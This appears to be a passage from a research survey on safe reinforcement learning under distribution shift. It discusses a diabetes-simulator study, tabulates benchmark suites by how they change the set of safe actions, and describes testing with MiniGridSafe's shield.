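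*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses simulated diabetes patients to test policies under changed dynamics. Policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them with new patients. For the stronger algorithms, adding a shield at test time increased the time that patients' blood glucose stayed within the target range by 13 to 14 per cent. The same dose can affect two patients differently, so some doses that were safe in training may be harmful in the test. The paper reports patients' glucose levels and clinical risk, but not how many safe doses remained.

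| Test suite | What changes | Effect on the number of safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lava World | The lava moves by one cell | Little change intended |
| Safety-Gymnasium navigation | Higher levels add obstacles | Probably falls, not measured |
| Damaged running robots | Legs disappear and return | Unclear, may rise |
| Safe Continual World | The arm's job | Unclear, not measured |
| Diabetes simulator | The patient | Unclear, not measured |
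| Merging traffic | Density, speed and aggressiveness | Probably falls in dense traffic, not reported |
| MiniGridSafe | Whatever the tester sets | Can be calculated for every state |

Of these suites, MiniGridSafe is best for removing safe actions in controlled steps. When no action meets the threshold, its shield allows only the least risky actions, so a tester can also see exactly when the fallback should begin.

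Pranger and Könighofer have so far used it to compare training with and without a shield on grids that stay the same. On a slippery grid, shielded agents rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded agent learned to reach the goal but had accidents throughout training. Testing a change in the environment would require a second grid and an agent that still has the shield from the first. The test would also have to be small, because the software currently stores every state individually.
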